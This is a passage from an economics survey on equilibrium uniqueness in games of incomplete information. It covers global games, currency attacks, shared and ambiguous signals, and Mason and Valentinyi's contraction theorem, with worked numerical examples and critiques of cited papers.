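Let *m* be the speculators' risk aversion multiplied by the standard deviation of the random supply. The precision of the price as a signal is *A* = *B*²/*m*², so the condition for a single equilibrium, *A*²/*B* ≤ 2π, becomes *B*³/*m*⁴ ≤ 2π. (In the working paper, risk aversion is on the wrong side of this condition; the form here follows from the paper's formula for the price.) If *m* = 1 and *B* rises from 1 to 2, *A* rises from 1 to 4 and *A*²/*B* rises from 1 to 8, which exceeds 2π (about 6.28). If *A* had stayed at 1, the ratio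 would have fallen to 0.5.

Small private errors now guarantee several equilibria, which reverses the earlier result. As the errors vanish, a currency of intermediate strength can either collapse or survive, as it can when everyone knows θ. Even when the equilibrium is unique, smaller private errors make the outcome depend more on the random supply.

The reversal depends on how people trade. In another version, speculators don't mind risk but pay a transaction cost that rises with the square of the amount they trade. This cost limits how much they trade even when their signals are very accurate, which in turn limits how precise the price can become. Small enough errors in private signals then produce a single equilibrium again. But if the asset's payoff depends on the size of the attack instead of on θ, several equilibria return even with this cost. Speculators then take a high price as a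 sign of a small attack and a high payoff, so demand can rise with the price, and more than one price can balance supply and demand.

Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski put the attack inside the financial market, in a model where a central bank may devalue because it has lost too many reserves or because interest rates are too high. Angeletos and Werning report that this model also has several equilibria when errors in private information are small.

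### Policy and past attacks

An authority that knows more than the public can reveal some of it through its policy. A central bank that knows θ has little reason to bear the cost of raising interest rates if the currency is safe anyway or beyond saving. Speculators who see a rise can therefore infer that θ is probably in between, and they know everyone else can infer this too. Whether the rise is worth its cost depends in turn on how speculators interpret it. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan studied this problem in 2006 and, according to *Coordination with Local Information* (Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues, 2016), showed that a policymaker's action can serve as a public signal and restore several equilibria where there would otherwise be one.

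This channel requires people to ask why the authority acted. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a government and an opposition leader who both know θ and can both distort citizens' private signals, which citizens are assumed to take at face value. Propaganda then shifts what citizens believe about the government's strength, but they learn nothing from the decision to send it.

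Past attacks also provide public information, as Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan showed in 2007. If the fixed rate in the earlier currency example survives a first attack, everyone learns that θ is above 0.7. The argument against "nobody attacks" started from very weak economies, which are now ruled out. A speculator who attacks alone is now certain to fail, so "nobody attacks again" is an equilibrium. If a second attack can also be an equilibrium, given what speculators have learnt in the meantime, there are at least two equilibria.

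### Signals shared within groups

Some information reaches several players but not all of them, so it is neither public nor private. Some protesters may hear the same rumour from friends, and messages between AI agents could spread information in a similar way. Dahleh and colleagues study such signals in a game that is essentially the investment game with the scale of θ reversed. The reversal does not affect the figures below.

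When three players each have their own signal, the only equilibrium cut-off is 1/2. If all three see the same signal, any cut-off between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. If only players 2 and 3 share a signal, they can predict each other exactly, so each can act because the other acts, or stay out because the other stays out. They still cannot predict player 1, which limits how far they can move the cut-off. As the errors in the signals vanish, any cut-off between 1/3 and 2/3 is possible.

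The same calculation works for any number of players if each sees one signal. The width of the range in which theory leaves the outcome open is the probability that two players chosen at random see the same signal. For 100 players, the formula gives:

| Who shares a signal | Range of possible cut-offs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 only |
| Ten groups of 10 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| One group of 50, the rest separate | 0.38 to 0.62 |
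| Two groups of 50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Everyone | 0 to 1 |

In a very large population, small groups therefore hardly matter. Several equilibria remain only if some signal reaches a substantial share of all the players.

When players can see more than one signal, the pattern of sharing matters as well as the amount. Dahleh and colleagues prove that several equilibria exist if some group shares no signal with outsiders and its members can be ordered so that each sees everything the previous one sees. For example, player 1 might see one signal, and player 2 might see that signal and one more. Player 2 then knows what player 1 will do and copies it whenever the estimated state is in the range where neither action is dominant. Player 1 knows this, so the two can use their shared signal to coordinate.

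The equilibrium can still be unique when players' information overlaps. Suppose there are three signals and each of three players sees a different pair of them. Any two players share one signal, but each also sees one that the other does not. The equilibrium is then unique if the errors are large enough. It is also unique if player 1 sees only the first signal, player 2 sees the first and second, and player 3 sees only the second. Player 2 can predict both of the others, but players 1 and 3 cannot predict each other. Adding a fourth player who sees only the second signal brings several equilibria back, because players 3 and 4 then have identical information.

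These results assume that everyone knows who sees which signal. Dahleh and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about this changes the equilibria only slightly.

### Signals of unknown quality

Morris and Shin's condition assumes that players know how accurate their signals are. In Ui's model, players know only a range for the accuracy, and they judge each action by its worst expected payoff across that range. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion.

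In his simplest example, a project is good or bad with equal probability. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and the project succeeds only if it is good and more than two thirds of the players invest. Without further information, there are two equilibria, one where everybody invests and one where nobody does. Each player then gets a private signal that is correct with probability *p*, but the players know only that *p* is between 1/2 and 1.

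A player with a bad signal considers the possibility that *p* is 1, in which case the project is certainly bad, and does not invest. A player with a good signal considers the possibility that *p* is 1/2. Half of the others would then have bad signals and stay out, so too few would invest for the project to succeed. This player therefore does not invest either, and the only equilibrium is that nobody invests. If players knew that *p* was 1/2, there would again be two equilibria, even though their signals would be useless.

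Ui finds the same effect in the investment game when the public signal is below 1/2. With a public signal of 0.4 and a public precision of 2, there are three equilibria if players know that the private precision is 0.1. If they know only that it is between 0.0001 and 0.1, there is a single equilibrium, in which they act only after extremely high signals. More generally, the equilibrium is unique if the highest possible precision is high enough for a given lowest one, or if the lowest is low enough for a given highest one.

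The equilibrium is unique because players are cautious. They assume the worst about how accurate the news is, so they favour the action with a guaranteed payoff. In a currency attack, that action is to stay out, so news of uncertain quality makes a crisis less likely. When creditors decide whether to renew a loan, it is to refuse, so the same kind of news makes a crisis more likely. The result would not apply to players who average over the possible accuracies.

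Mitkov (2025) obtains a unique prediction without any uncertainty about θ. According to *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026), players in his model receive private information about a "sunspot", a random event that does not affect payoffs but can influence what players expect of one another. The model then determines a single probability that they coordinate.

### Several equilibria without public information

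Games with private signals can also have several equilibria when there is almost no public information. In Lukyanov and Yosifov's model of a currency attack, a large investor wants the fixed rate to survive and can pay to defend it. The investor has a private signal and decides at the same time as the many small traders, so they learn nothing from the investor's decision.

Defending is worthwhile for the investor only at intermediate signals, because a very weak currency will fall anyway and a strong one will hold without help. In the main example, a defence offsets an attack by 80% of the traders. Defending costs the investor 0.71, and saving the fixed rate is worth 1. Attacking costs a trader 0.919 and pays 1 if it succeeds. A computer-assisted proof shows that there are exactly three equilibria in which all traders use the same threshold.

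| Traders attack if their signal is below | The investor defends at signals between | A defence would decide the outcome for θ between |
|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | −0.49 and −0.13 | −0.62 and 0.00 |
| −0.56 | −0.24 and −0.16 | −0.44 and 0.04 |
| −0.41 | Never | −0.36 and 0.08 |

When traders attack less readily, a defence would change the outcome in a wider range of states, so the investor defends at more signals, which makes traders even less willing to attack. The common prior's precision is only 0.001, far too low to produce several equilibria on its own.

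Lukyanov and Yosifov chose these numbers to prove that such a case exists, and they make no claim about how often it occurs. At least three equilibria remain when the cost of defending is between 0.70 and 0.72 and the cost of attacking is between 0.909 and 0.929. This count excludes equilibria in which traders use different thresholds or none. If defending costs more than about 0.93, the investor never defends and the usual single threshold equilibrium survives. Other models with a large player have a unique equilibrium. Corsetti and colleagues proved this for a large trader who joins the attack, and Jann and Schottmüller proved it for a defender who secretly chooses how much to invest in defense, provided there are enough potential attackers.

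Selection of a single equilibrium can also fail when players have more than two actions. In *Essays on Information Economics*, Veiel (2025) studies two players whose actions are complements and who each see the game's payoff table with a small private error. With two actions, vanishing errors almost always select one equilibrium. With more actions and symmetric errors, Veiel shows that they select one if and only if the payoffs have a generalised ordinal potential. This looser kind of potential must rise whenever a player gains by changing only their own action, but not necessarily by the amount gained. It cannot exist if a series of such changes can lead the players back to their original actions, and Veiel gives an example of how easily the condition fails.

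Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's theorem allows many actions, but it concerns uncertainty about a single number θ, and errors in a whole payoff table may not reduce to that. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) identifies one class of games that meets Veiel's condition with any number of actions. These are games of complements in which each player's payoff is the product of two numbers, one that depends on their own action and one that depends on the other player's. The paper proves without Veiel's theorem that these games have the required potential, but it relies on that theorem to show that they have a single equilibrium. The theorem was still in an unpublished working paper when the 2026 paper appeared.

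## Uniqueness without strategic complements: monotone responses and contraction

In global games, round-by-round deletion selects one equilibrium because each player has more reason to act as the others act more. When two airlines consider a route that can support only one, each has less reason to enter if the other does. Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, found a condition for a single equilibrium that covers both situations. It suits players who differ a good deal in what they want and can infer little about others' types from their own, whereas players in a global game have almost the same information about a common state.

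The argument requires a player's own type to affect its choice more than the other players' strategies do. If the others change their strategies, the player's best response then changes by less. Two different equilibria would require best responses to change by as much as the strategies they respond to, so there can be only one.

### The two-player example with spread-out types

In the two-player example, the payoff from acting is *t* − *c*, plus *b* if the other player also acts. Suppose the two types are drawn independently and uniformly from a range of width *W* centred on *c* − *b*/2. A player whose type is at the centre is indifferent between acting and not acting if the other player acts with probability 1/2.

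Suppose player 2 acts when its type is above a cut-off that lies a distance *x* above the centre. Player 2 then acts with probability 1/2 − *x*/*W*, so player 1 is indifferent at

*c* − *b*(1/2 − *x*/*W*) = (*c* − *b*/2) + (*b*/*W*)*x*.

Measured from the centre, each player's best cut-off is therefore *b*/*W* times the other's.

With *c* = 1, *b* = 1 and *W* = 2, types run from −0.5 to 1.5, as in the earlier case with a single equilibrium, and the factor is 1/2. With *b* = −1, the factor is −1/2. In both cases *x* must equal *x*/4, so *x* is 0 and the equilibrium is unique. Both players then act when their type is above the centre, which is 0.5 for complements and 1.5 for substitutes.

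With *W* = 0.5, the factor is 2 or −2. Cutting off at the centre is still an equilibrium, but there are two more, with cut-offs outside the range of types.

| *b* = 1, types from 0.25 to 0.75 | *b* = −1, types from 1.25 to 1.75 |
|---|---|
| Both always act | Player 1 always acts, player 2 never does |
| Neither ever acts | Player 2 always acts, player 1 never does |
| Each acts if its type is above 0.5 | Each acts if its type is above 1.5 |

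To see the difference, suppose player 1 wrongly thinks that player 2's cut-off is 0.04 above the centre and responds to that, player 2 responds to player 1, and so on. Their cut-offs, measured from the centre, are as follows.

| | *W* = 2, *b* = 1 | *W* = 2, *b* = −1 | *W* = 0.5, *b* = 1 | *W* = 0.5, *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about player 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Player 1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
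| Player 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Player 1 | 0.005 | −0.005 | Never acts | Always acts |
| Player 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Never acts | Never acts |

The error halves at each step when types are widely spread. When they are close together, it doubles until the players reach one of the equilibria at the edge, and a guess of −0.04 would have led them to the opposite one. At the borderline, *W* = |*b*|, any cut-off within the range is an equilibrium with complements if both players use it.

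### The theorem and its proof

Mason and Valentinyi impose two conditions on the gain a player expects from choosing a higher action instead of a lower one. In the example, this gain is the expected payoff from acting.

One condition is called uniform strict single-crossing. The gain from a higher action must rise with the player's own type at a rate of at least some positive number φ₁, whatever strategies the others use, even if they act only when their types are low. A higher type then never prefers a lower action than a lower type does, so every best response is monotone, and so is every equilibrium.

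The other condition limits the influence of a player's opponents. If their strategies change by a distance *d*, the player's gain must change by no more than φ₂ times *d*. With two actions, the distance between two strategies is the distance between their cut-offs. With more actions, a monotone strategy has several switching points, and the distance is the largest gap between corresponding ones. If several opponents change their strategies, *d* is the largest of their individual changes.

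The theorem is that if φ₂ is smaller than φ₁, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is in monotone strategies.

The proof is short for two players with two actions. Suppose player 2's cut-off moves from *h* to *h*′, and player 1's best cut-off moves from *k* to *k*′ in response. A player 1 of type *k* had a gain of zero when player 2 used *h*. Now that player 2 uses *h*′, this type's gain is at most φ₂|*h* − *h*′| away from zero. Since the gain changes by at least φ₁ for each unit of type, the new indifferent type cannot be far away:

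|*k* − *k*′| ≤ (φ₂/φ₁)|*h* − *h*′|.

Suppose the game had two equilibria, with a gap between each player's two cut-offs. Each player's gap would have to be smaller than the other's, which is impossible unless both gaps are zero, so the two equilibria are the same. A mapping that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor is a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the mapping repeatedly approaches it from any starting point. Here, the fixed point is the equilibrium, and players approach it by repeatedly responding to each other's latest strategies, as in the table above. In the example, φ₁ is 1 and φ₂ is |*b*|/*W*.

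Mason and Valentinyi say that without complements and dominance regions, one cannot use iterated deletion to find the equilibrium. In games with two actions, however, deletion works when their inequality holds. With *W* = 2 and *b* = −1, for example, player 1's best cut-off is within 0.5 of the centre whatever it believes about player 2. Player 2 can work this out, so its cut-off must be within 0.25, which puts player 1's within 0.125, and so on. More generally, a player who is unsure of the other's strategy averages its gains over the strategies it considers possible, so each round of reasoning shrinks the range of possible cut-offs by at least the factor φ₂/φ₁. The equilibrium is therefore predictable in the stronger sense that players can reach it by reasoning, as well as by repeatedly adjusting to each other.

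### Conditions on payoffs and types

φ₁ and φ₂ can be hard to check directly, because they concern expected payoffs against every possible strategy. Mason and Valentinyi therefore derive them from five constants that describe the payoffs and the distribution of types. Each payoff constant is measured per unit of the player's own action.

| Constant | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
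| δ | The least by which one more unit of a player's own type raises the gain from a higher action, if nothing else changes | 1 |
| ω | The largest gain or loss from choosing the higher action | The size of *b* |
| κ | The most that a change in the others' actions can alter this gain | The size of *b* |
| ι | How quickly a player's beliefs about the others' types change with its own type | 0 |
| ν | The highest density of another player's type, given one's own | 1/*W* |

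The constants only have to hold for types that have no dominant action, since the other types' choices are already settled. There is a single equilibrium if

δ > ιω + νκ.

The term ιω is needed because differences in beliefs can make best responses non-monotone. A higher type has a direct reason to choose the higher action, but it may also hold different beliefs about the others. For example, an airline with low costs may suspect that its rival also has low costs and stay out for that reason. To define ι, Mason and Valentinyi take the relative difference between the probability densities that describe two types' beliefs about the other players, where both types belong to the same player. They require the standard deviation of this difference to be at most ι times the distance between the types. For types that are close together, this limits the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive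 the likelihood of the others' types is to the player's own. Different beliefs can then lower the gain by at most ιω per unit of type, which leaves φ₁ = δ − ιω. The condition is easiest to meet when types are independent, because ι is then zero.

The term νκ limits how many players can be close to indifferent. When a rival's cut-off moves by *d*, the rival changes its action only if its type lies between the old and new cut-offs. This has probability at most ν*d*, and the change affects the player's gain by at most κ, so φ₂ = νκ. If many possible types are crowded into a narrow range around the cut-off, a slight shift in it can change the actions of a large share of them.

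The highest density of a normal distribution is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation *s*. With independent normal types, the two-player example therefore has a single equilibrium whenever *s* is above 0.4 × |*b*|, for both complements and substitutes. An earlier draft, *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information* (Mason and Valentinyi, 2003), opens with a version of this case.

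Uniqueness depends less on the overall spread of types than on how many players are near the margin, because only undecided types can switch. If 45% of players would act in any case, 45% would never act, and the remaining 10% are spread evenly between them, then with *b* = 1 the density of undecided types is 0.1. A second equilibrium is impossible because too few players would ever switch.

Mason and Valentinyi do not assume dominance regions, and they present this as an advantage over global games. But at least with two actions and independent types, their condition implies that some types have a dominant action. If the density of types never exceeds ν, the types must cover a range at least 1/ν wide. The types without a dominant action cover a range at most κ/δ wide, and the condition makes κ/δ smaller than 1/ν. Unlike in global games, one dominance region is enough. For example, let *b*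 = 1 and *c* = 1, and let types be spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.6. Acting is dominant for types above 1, refusing is dominant for no type, and in the only equilibrium both players always act.

### More than one opponent

The formula φ₂ = νκ can fail when a player has several opponents. In their proof, Mason and Valentinyi treat the probability that at least one opponent changes its action as no larger than the highest probability that any single opponent does. With two opponents, the first probability can be almost twice the second.

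This can produce several equilibria even though the five constants meet the condition. Suppose three players have independent types spread evenly between 0 and 1.5. A player of type *t* gets *t* − 1.53 from acting, plus 1 if at least one of the others acts. Here δ and κ are both 1, ι is 0 and ν is 0.67, so the condition holds. Yet there is an equilibrium in which nobody acts, since even the highest type would lose 0.03 by acting alone. In a second equilibrium, players act if their type is above 0.855, and in a third, they act if it is above 1.395. At a cut-off of 0.855, each opponent stays out with probability 0.57, so both stay out with probability 0.325. A player at the cut-off therefore gets the bonus with probability 0.675 and breaks even on average.

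With two actions, the remedy is to add up the largest effect that each opponent could have on its own. In this game either opponent can change the bonus from 0 to 1, so the total is 2. φ₂ is then 1.33, which is too large. The theorem about φ₁ and φ₂ is unaffected, because the error is only in the step that derives φ₂ from the payoffs.

Whether a larger population makes uniqueness harder to establish therefore depends on how the others' actions combine. If the bonus is *b* times the share of the others who act, each opponent contributes only *b* divided by the number of opponents, so the total stays at *b* however many there are. But a bonus that depends on reaching a threshold can produce two equilibria even in a very large population. Suppose that acting pays *t*, plus 1 if at least half of the players act, and that types are normal with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. If players expect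 no bonus, only those with types above 0 act, which is 31% of the population, so no bonus is paid. If they expect the bonus, those with types above −1 act, which is 69%, so the bonus is paid.

The 2003 draft claims that enough dispersion always produces a single equilibrium if the effect of the share who act is continuous and bounded. For an effect of this size, it puts the required standard deviation at 0.4. But its calculation treats each player as if they were affected by one other player chosen at random. With a payoff that rises steeply but continuously around one half, both of these equilibria would still exist.

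### Firms that choose quantities

Competition between firms is a natural application because firms' outputs are often substitutes. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on total output. Mason and Valentinyi define a firm's type as minus its cost per unit, so more efficient firms have higher types. A firm's profit is its output times the sum of the price and its type, so δ equals 1 for any demand curve.

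They then assume that the price is α minus β times total output and that costs are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of a firm's cost follows a normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of that logarithm. They conclude that there is a single equilibrium if

1 > 2β × exp(σ²/2)/(σ√(2π)).

The fraction is the highest density of costs, ν, but the factor 2 does not follow from the paper's constants, δ = 1, ι = 0 and κ = β. The value of κ is also wrong, because it leaves out the number of firms and how much they produce. By definition, κ is the most that the others' actions can change the gain from one more unit of output. If *N* − 1 rivals each go from producing nothing to some maximum *q*, the price falls by β(*N* − 1)*q*.

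A firm never wants to produce more than α/(2β), which is what a monopolist without costs would produce. With this maximum, κ is (*N* − 1)α/2 and the condition becomes

1 > (*N* − 1) × (α/2) × exp(σ²/2)/(σ√(2π)),

if the demand curve is linear throughout. The slope β has dropped out because firms produce less when the price reacts more strongly to output. The highest density of costs is smallest when σ is 1, at about 0.66. With α = 1, the condition can therefore hold for up to four firms but not for five. This weakens one of the attractions of the result. Mason and Valentinyi point out that the usual contraction argument for linear demand fails with more than two firms, but their own condition also becomes harder to meet as firms are added.

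Another of the paper's applications shows why a player's type has to matter whatever the others do. Traders search for partners, and a trader's payoff is its own effort times (1 + the total effort of the others) times a value that rises with its type, minus the cost of the effort. The 1 means that a trader can find a partner even if nobody else is searching. Without it, effort would be useless to every type when the others make none, and no positive φ₁ would exist. The paper illustrates this application with only two types, but the theorem does not cover that case because two separate types have no density. A tiny shift in a cut-off can therefore change what half of the players do.

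### Auctions

Auctions are harder because payoffs jump. A bidder who raises a bid by a cent may go from losing to winning, so no finite ω or κ exists. Mason and Valentinyi therefore restrict attention to strategies in which a one-unit rise in a bidder's type raises its bid by at least 1/*K* and at most *K*, for some fixed *K* ≥ 1. Any uniqueness result then applies only to these strategies, and there may be other equilibria outside this set.

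Their sufficient condition for auctions is

η*m*/*K* > τ*K* + (*K* + ω)*M*,

where *m* and *M* are the lowest and highest densities of the others' types, η is how much the value of winning rises with a bidder's type, τ is how quickly beliefs change with type, and ω is how much the value of winning depends on the bid. For a first-price auction in which the winner gets *t* minus the bid, they give η = 1 and ω = 1. Since *K* is at least 1, the left side is then at most *m* and the right side is more than 2*M*, so no distribution of types can meet the condition. The theorem therefore says nothing about this auction, which is the paper's own illustration.

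### Monotone equilibria without uniqueness

Other researchers have shown under different conditions that monotone equilibria exist, but not that there is only one. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information*, requires only that a player's best response is monotone when the others' strategies are monotone, in the sense that the gain from a higher action changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, as the player's type rises. The gain can rise arbitrarily slowly with type, and the others' strategies can have a large effect on it. With a finite number of actions, a monotone strategy can be described by a list of the types at which the player switches to a higher action. Athey uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some combination of these lists is an equilibrium. Su and Xu (2025) explain in *Existence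 and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* that she extends the result to continuous actions by taking the limit of equilibria of games with finitely many actions.

Athey's conditions and Mason and Valentinyi's each allow cases that the other rules out. Athey's condition holds, for example, when actions are complements, higher types of any player favour higher actions, and types are affiliated, which roughly means that a high type makes high types of the other players more likely. Affiliation allows types to be very closely related, but only positively. Mason and Valentinyi also allow a negative relationship, if it is weak. McAdams extended Athey's result to actions and types with several dimensions, and Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, extended both results, with applications to auctions of several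 units in which bidders dislike risk.

With complements, Van Zandt and Vives show in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* that the largest and smallest equilibria are also monotone under two conditions. An increase in any player's type must make higher actions more attractive, and an increase in a player's own type must not lead that player to expect lower types from the others.

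In the example with *W* = 0.5, both versions meet Athey's condition, because types are independent and the gain from acting rises with a player's type, but both have three monotone equilibria. The version with complements also meets Van Zandt and Vives's conditions. In its largest equilibrium both players always act, and in its smallest neither ever does, so knowing these two equilibria doesn't tell an analyst whether anyone will act. Athey remarked that games of this kind have no general contraction theorem. Mason and Valentinyi agree in their 2003 draft, and say they obtain a stronger result only because they make stronger assumptions.

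### Single equilibria that the condition misses

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails it may still have a single equilibrium. In the two-player example with *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, suppose types are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.1. The width is again 0.5 and the factor *b*/*W* is 2, but the range is no longer centred on 0.5. The 20% of types above 1 act whatever they expect the other player to do. Given this, all types above 0.8 act, which is 60% of types. When at least 60% of types act, the rest do better by acting too, so the only equilibrium is that both players always act.

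The same shift does not help with substitutes. With *b* = −1, let types be spread evenly between 1.6 and 2.1, so that again 20% of them always act. If player 1 always acts, player 2 acts only when its type is above 2. Since player 2 then acts only 20% of the time, player 1 prefers to act at every type, and this is an equilibrium. Reversing the roles gives a second equilibrium, and in a third both players act when their types are above 1.73. There is no chain reaction because players who are certain to act make acting less attractive to the others.

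With more players, though, a game of substitutes can have a single equilibrium when the matching game of complements has several. Suppose there are three players, acting pays *t* − *c* plus *b* for each of the others who acts, and types are independent and spread evenly over a width of 1.5, centred on *c* − *b*. With two opponents, φ₂ is 2/1.5, or 1.33, so the condition fails whether *b* is 1 or −1. With complements, "always act" and "never act" are both equilibria, whereas with substitutes the only equilibrium is for each player to act when its type is above the centre. But if all three players keep responding at the same time to one another's latest cut-offs, they move further from this equilibrium. If their cut-offs all start 0.03 above the centre, they move to 0.04 below it, then 0.053 above it, and eventually the players alternate between all acting and all staying out. So a game may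 still have a single equilibrium when the contraction argument fails, but players are no longer guaranteed to reach it by adjusting in this way.

Cournot competition with linear demand is similar. Su and Xu report a uniqueness condition due to Ui for games in which players choose from a continuous range. The condition holds when the matrix describing how each player's marginal payoff responds to everyone's choices is negative definite. Linear Cournot competition meets it for any number of firms, however similar their costs are, so the limit of four firms in the earlier calculation comes from the method of proof, not the market.

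Another approach examines best responses only at the equilibria. *Regularity and robustness in monotone Bayesian games* (2015) proves an index theorem for games with monotone strategies and applies it to uniqueness. Theorems of this kind assign each equilibrium a value of +1 or −1, depending on how best responses behave nearby, and the values must add up to +1. In the example with *W* = 0.5, the two equilibria at the edges each have the value +1 and the one at the centre has the value −1. Showing that any equilibrium must have the value +1 therefore proves that there is only one, even if best responses are not a contraction everywhere.

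Global games are probably the most important case that Mason and Valentinyi's condition does not cover. In the investment game with signal errors of 0.1, a shift of 0.01 in the other player's cut-off can change the probability that the other player acts by 0.028, whereas a rise of 0.01 in a player's own signal, taken alone, adds only 0.01 to its gain. By this measure, the other player's strategy matters almost three times as much as a player's own type. Yet Mathevet (2010), in *A contraction principle for finite global games*, proved that best responses are a contraction in a wide class of global games. Mathevet explains that complements create several equilibria, but private noise weakens the complements until only one equilibrium is left. A working-paper version, Mathevet (2005), also applied the argument to currency crises and search.

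In the investment game with errors of 0.1, a change in one player's cut-off moves the other's best cut-off by at most 74% of that change. With errors of 0.01, the limit is 97%, which is why deletion takes so many more rounds. The contraction never disappears completely, because a higher signal also gives a player more reason to expect the other to act, which adds to the signal's direct effect.

With substitutes, that expectation gives the player a reason not to act, so Mathevet's explanation does not apply directly. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) still extends the global games method to substitutes and to mixtures of substitutes and complements. The paper again uses deletion, and it relies on p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is best whenever the player thinks the others will play their part with probability at least *p*.

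## Why correlated information helps coordination games and hurts congestion games

Global games require nearly identical signals for a single equilibrium, whereas Mason and Valentinyi's theorem is easiest to apply when types are widely spread and unrelated. With correlated types, the two-player example shows how these requirements are compatible. Correlation makes a single equilibrium more likely when players gain from acting alike and less likely when they gain from acting differently.

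Suppose the two players' types are jointly normal, each with mean *c* − *b*/2 and standard deviation *s*, and their correlation *r* is zero or positive. A player with the mean type is then indifferent if the other acts with probability 1/2. A player whose type is *x* above the mean expects the other's type to be *rx* above the mean, with a standard deviation of *s*√(1 − *r*²).

### How one cut-off responds to the other

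The derivation below does not come from a published source, but a theorem by Ui, discussed later, confirms the part about complements.

If player 2 acts when its type is more than *h* above the mean, player 1 is indifferent at the distance *x* that solves

*x* + *b* × [Φ((*rx* − *h*)/(*s*√(1 − *r*²))) − 1/2] = 0.

Now let *h* rise slightly. Write *D* for the density that player 1 assigns to player 2's type at player 2's cut-off. The probability that player 2 acts falls by *D* for each unit of *h*, which changes player 1's gain by −*bD*. To restore indifference, player 1's cut-off has to move. Each unit of type adds 1 to the gain directly, and it also adds *brD*, because a higher type expects a higher type in the other player. The slope of player 1's cut-off in player 2's is therefore

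*bD*/(1 + *brD*).

For complements, this is below 1 if *bD*(1 − *r*) is below 1. For substitutes the slope is negative, and its size is below 1 if |*b*|*D*(1 + *r*) is below 1. The density *D* is at most 1/(*s*√(2π)√(1 − *r*²)), and inserting this value gives the two conditions:

- complements: |*b*| × √((1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)) < *s*√(2π)
- substitutes: |*b*| × √((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) < *s*√(2π)

When the relevant condition holds, the best-response map is a contraction, so only one pair of cut-offs is an equilibrium. Strategies without a cut-off cannot produce another equilibrium. With complements, round-by-round deletion eliminates them. With substitutes, the condition ensures that a player's gain rises with its type whatever the other player does, so its best response always has a cut-off. Each condition is sufficient for uniqueness whatever the mean. When the mean is *c* − *b*/2, each is also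 necessary, except in the borderline case, because further equilibria appear when it fails.

The factors 1 − *r* and 1 + *r* measure how much the gap between the other player's expected type and cut-off changes when both players shift their cut-offs. With complements, a second equilibrium needs both players to shift in the same direction. Suppose both raise their cut-offs by 0.1. A player at the new cut-off has a type 0.1 higher, so it expects the other's type to be 0.1 × *r* higher. The other's cut-off has risen by 0.1, so the gap has changed by only 0.1 × (1 − *r*). If *r* is close to 1, the player is about as unsure as before whether the other's type is above its cut-off, so its beliefs don't support the new cut-off.

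With substitutes, a second equilibrium requires the players' cut-offs to move apart. Suppose player 1 raises its cut-off by 0.1 and player 2 lowers its own by 0.1. When player 1's type is at its new cut-off, the gap between the type it expects player 2 to have and player 2's cut-off changes by 0.1 × (1 + *r*). Player 1 is then more confident that player 2 will act, so it has a reason to require a higher type before acting. The stronger the correlation, the more reason each player's change gives the other to move its cut-off in the opposite direction.

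The table shows how widely types must be spread for a single equilibrium when the bonus or penalty has a size of 1.

| Correlation *r* | Smallest *s*, complements | Smallest *s*, substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 5.63 |

Mason and Valentinyi's theorem works best near the top of this table, where types are unrelated. There, both kinds of game have the same requirement, and only dispersion can meet it. Global games belong at the bottom of the complements column, where almost no dispersion is needed.

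### One spread, two games

This example uses *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.8, so *s*√(2π) is about 2.005. The mean type is 0.5 in the game with *b* = 1 and 1.5 in the game with *b* = −1.

| Correlation *r* | Steepest slope, *b* = 1 | Steepest slope, *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.996 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | −2.48 |

With independent types, both games have a single equilibrium. The game of complements keeps it at every positive correlation, but the game of substitutes loses it at a correlation of about 0.60. (The slope for complements does creep back towards 1 at very high correlations and reaches 0.79 at *r* = 0.99, so the equilibrium stays unique but takes more rounds of reasoning to reach.)

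At *r* = 0.8, the game of substitutes has exactly three equilibria. In one, both players act when their type is above 1.5. In the other two, one player acts when their type is above 1.04, and the other only when theirs is above 1.96. Only types between 1 and 2 lack a dominant action, so in these two equilibria one player acts for nearly all of these types and the other for almost none. The favoured player acts 72% of the time and the other 28%.

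In the earlier example with uniform types, players who keep adjusting to each other end up in one of the two lopsided equilibria. Dekel and Pauzner (2017), in *Uniqueness, stability and comparative statics for two-person Bayesian games with strategic substitutes*, found the same pattern for many other distributions of independent types. They assume that the density of types has a single peak, that its logarithm is concave, and that the most common type would act even if the other player were certain to act. Such a game has either one equilibrium, which is symmetric and stable, or three, of which only the two lopsided ones are stable. It has three if the slope at the symmetric equilibrium is steeper than 1, and one otherwise.

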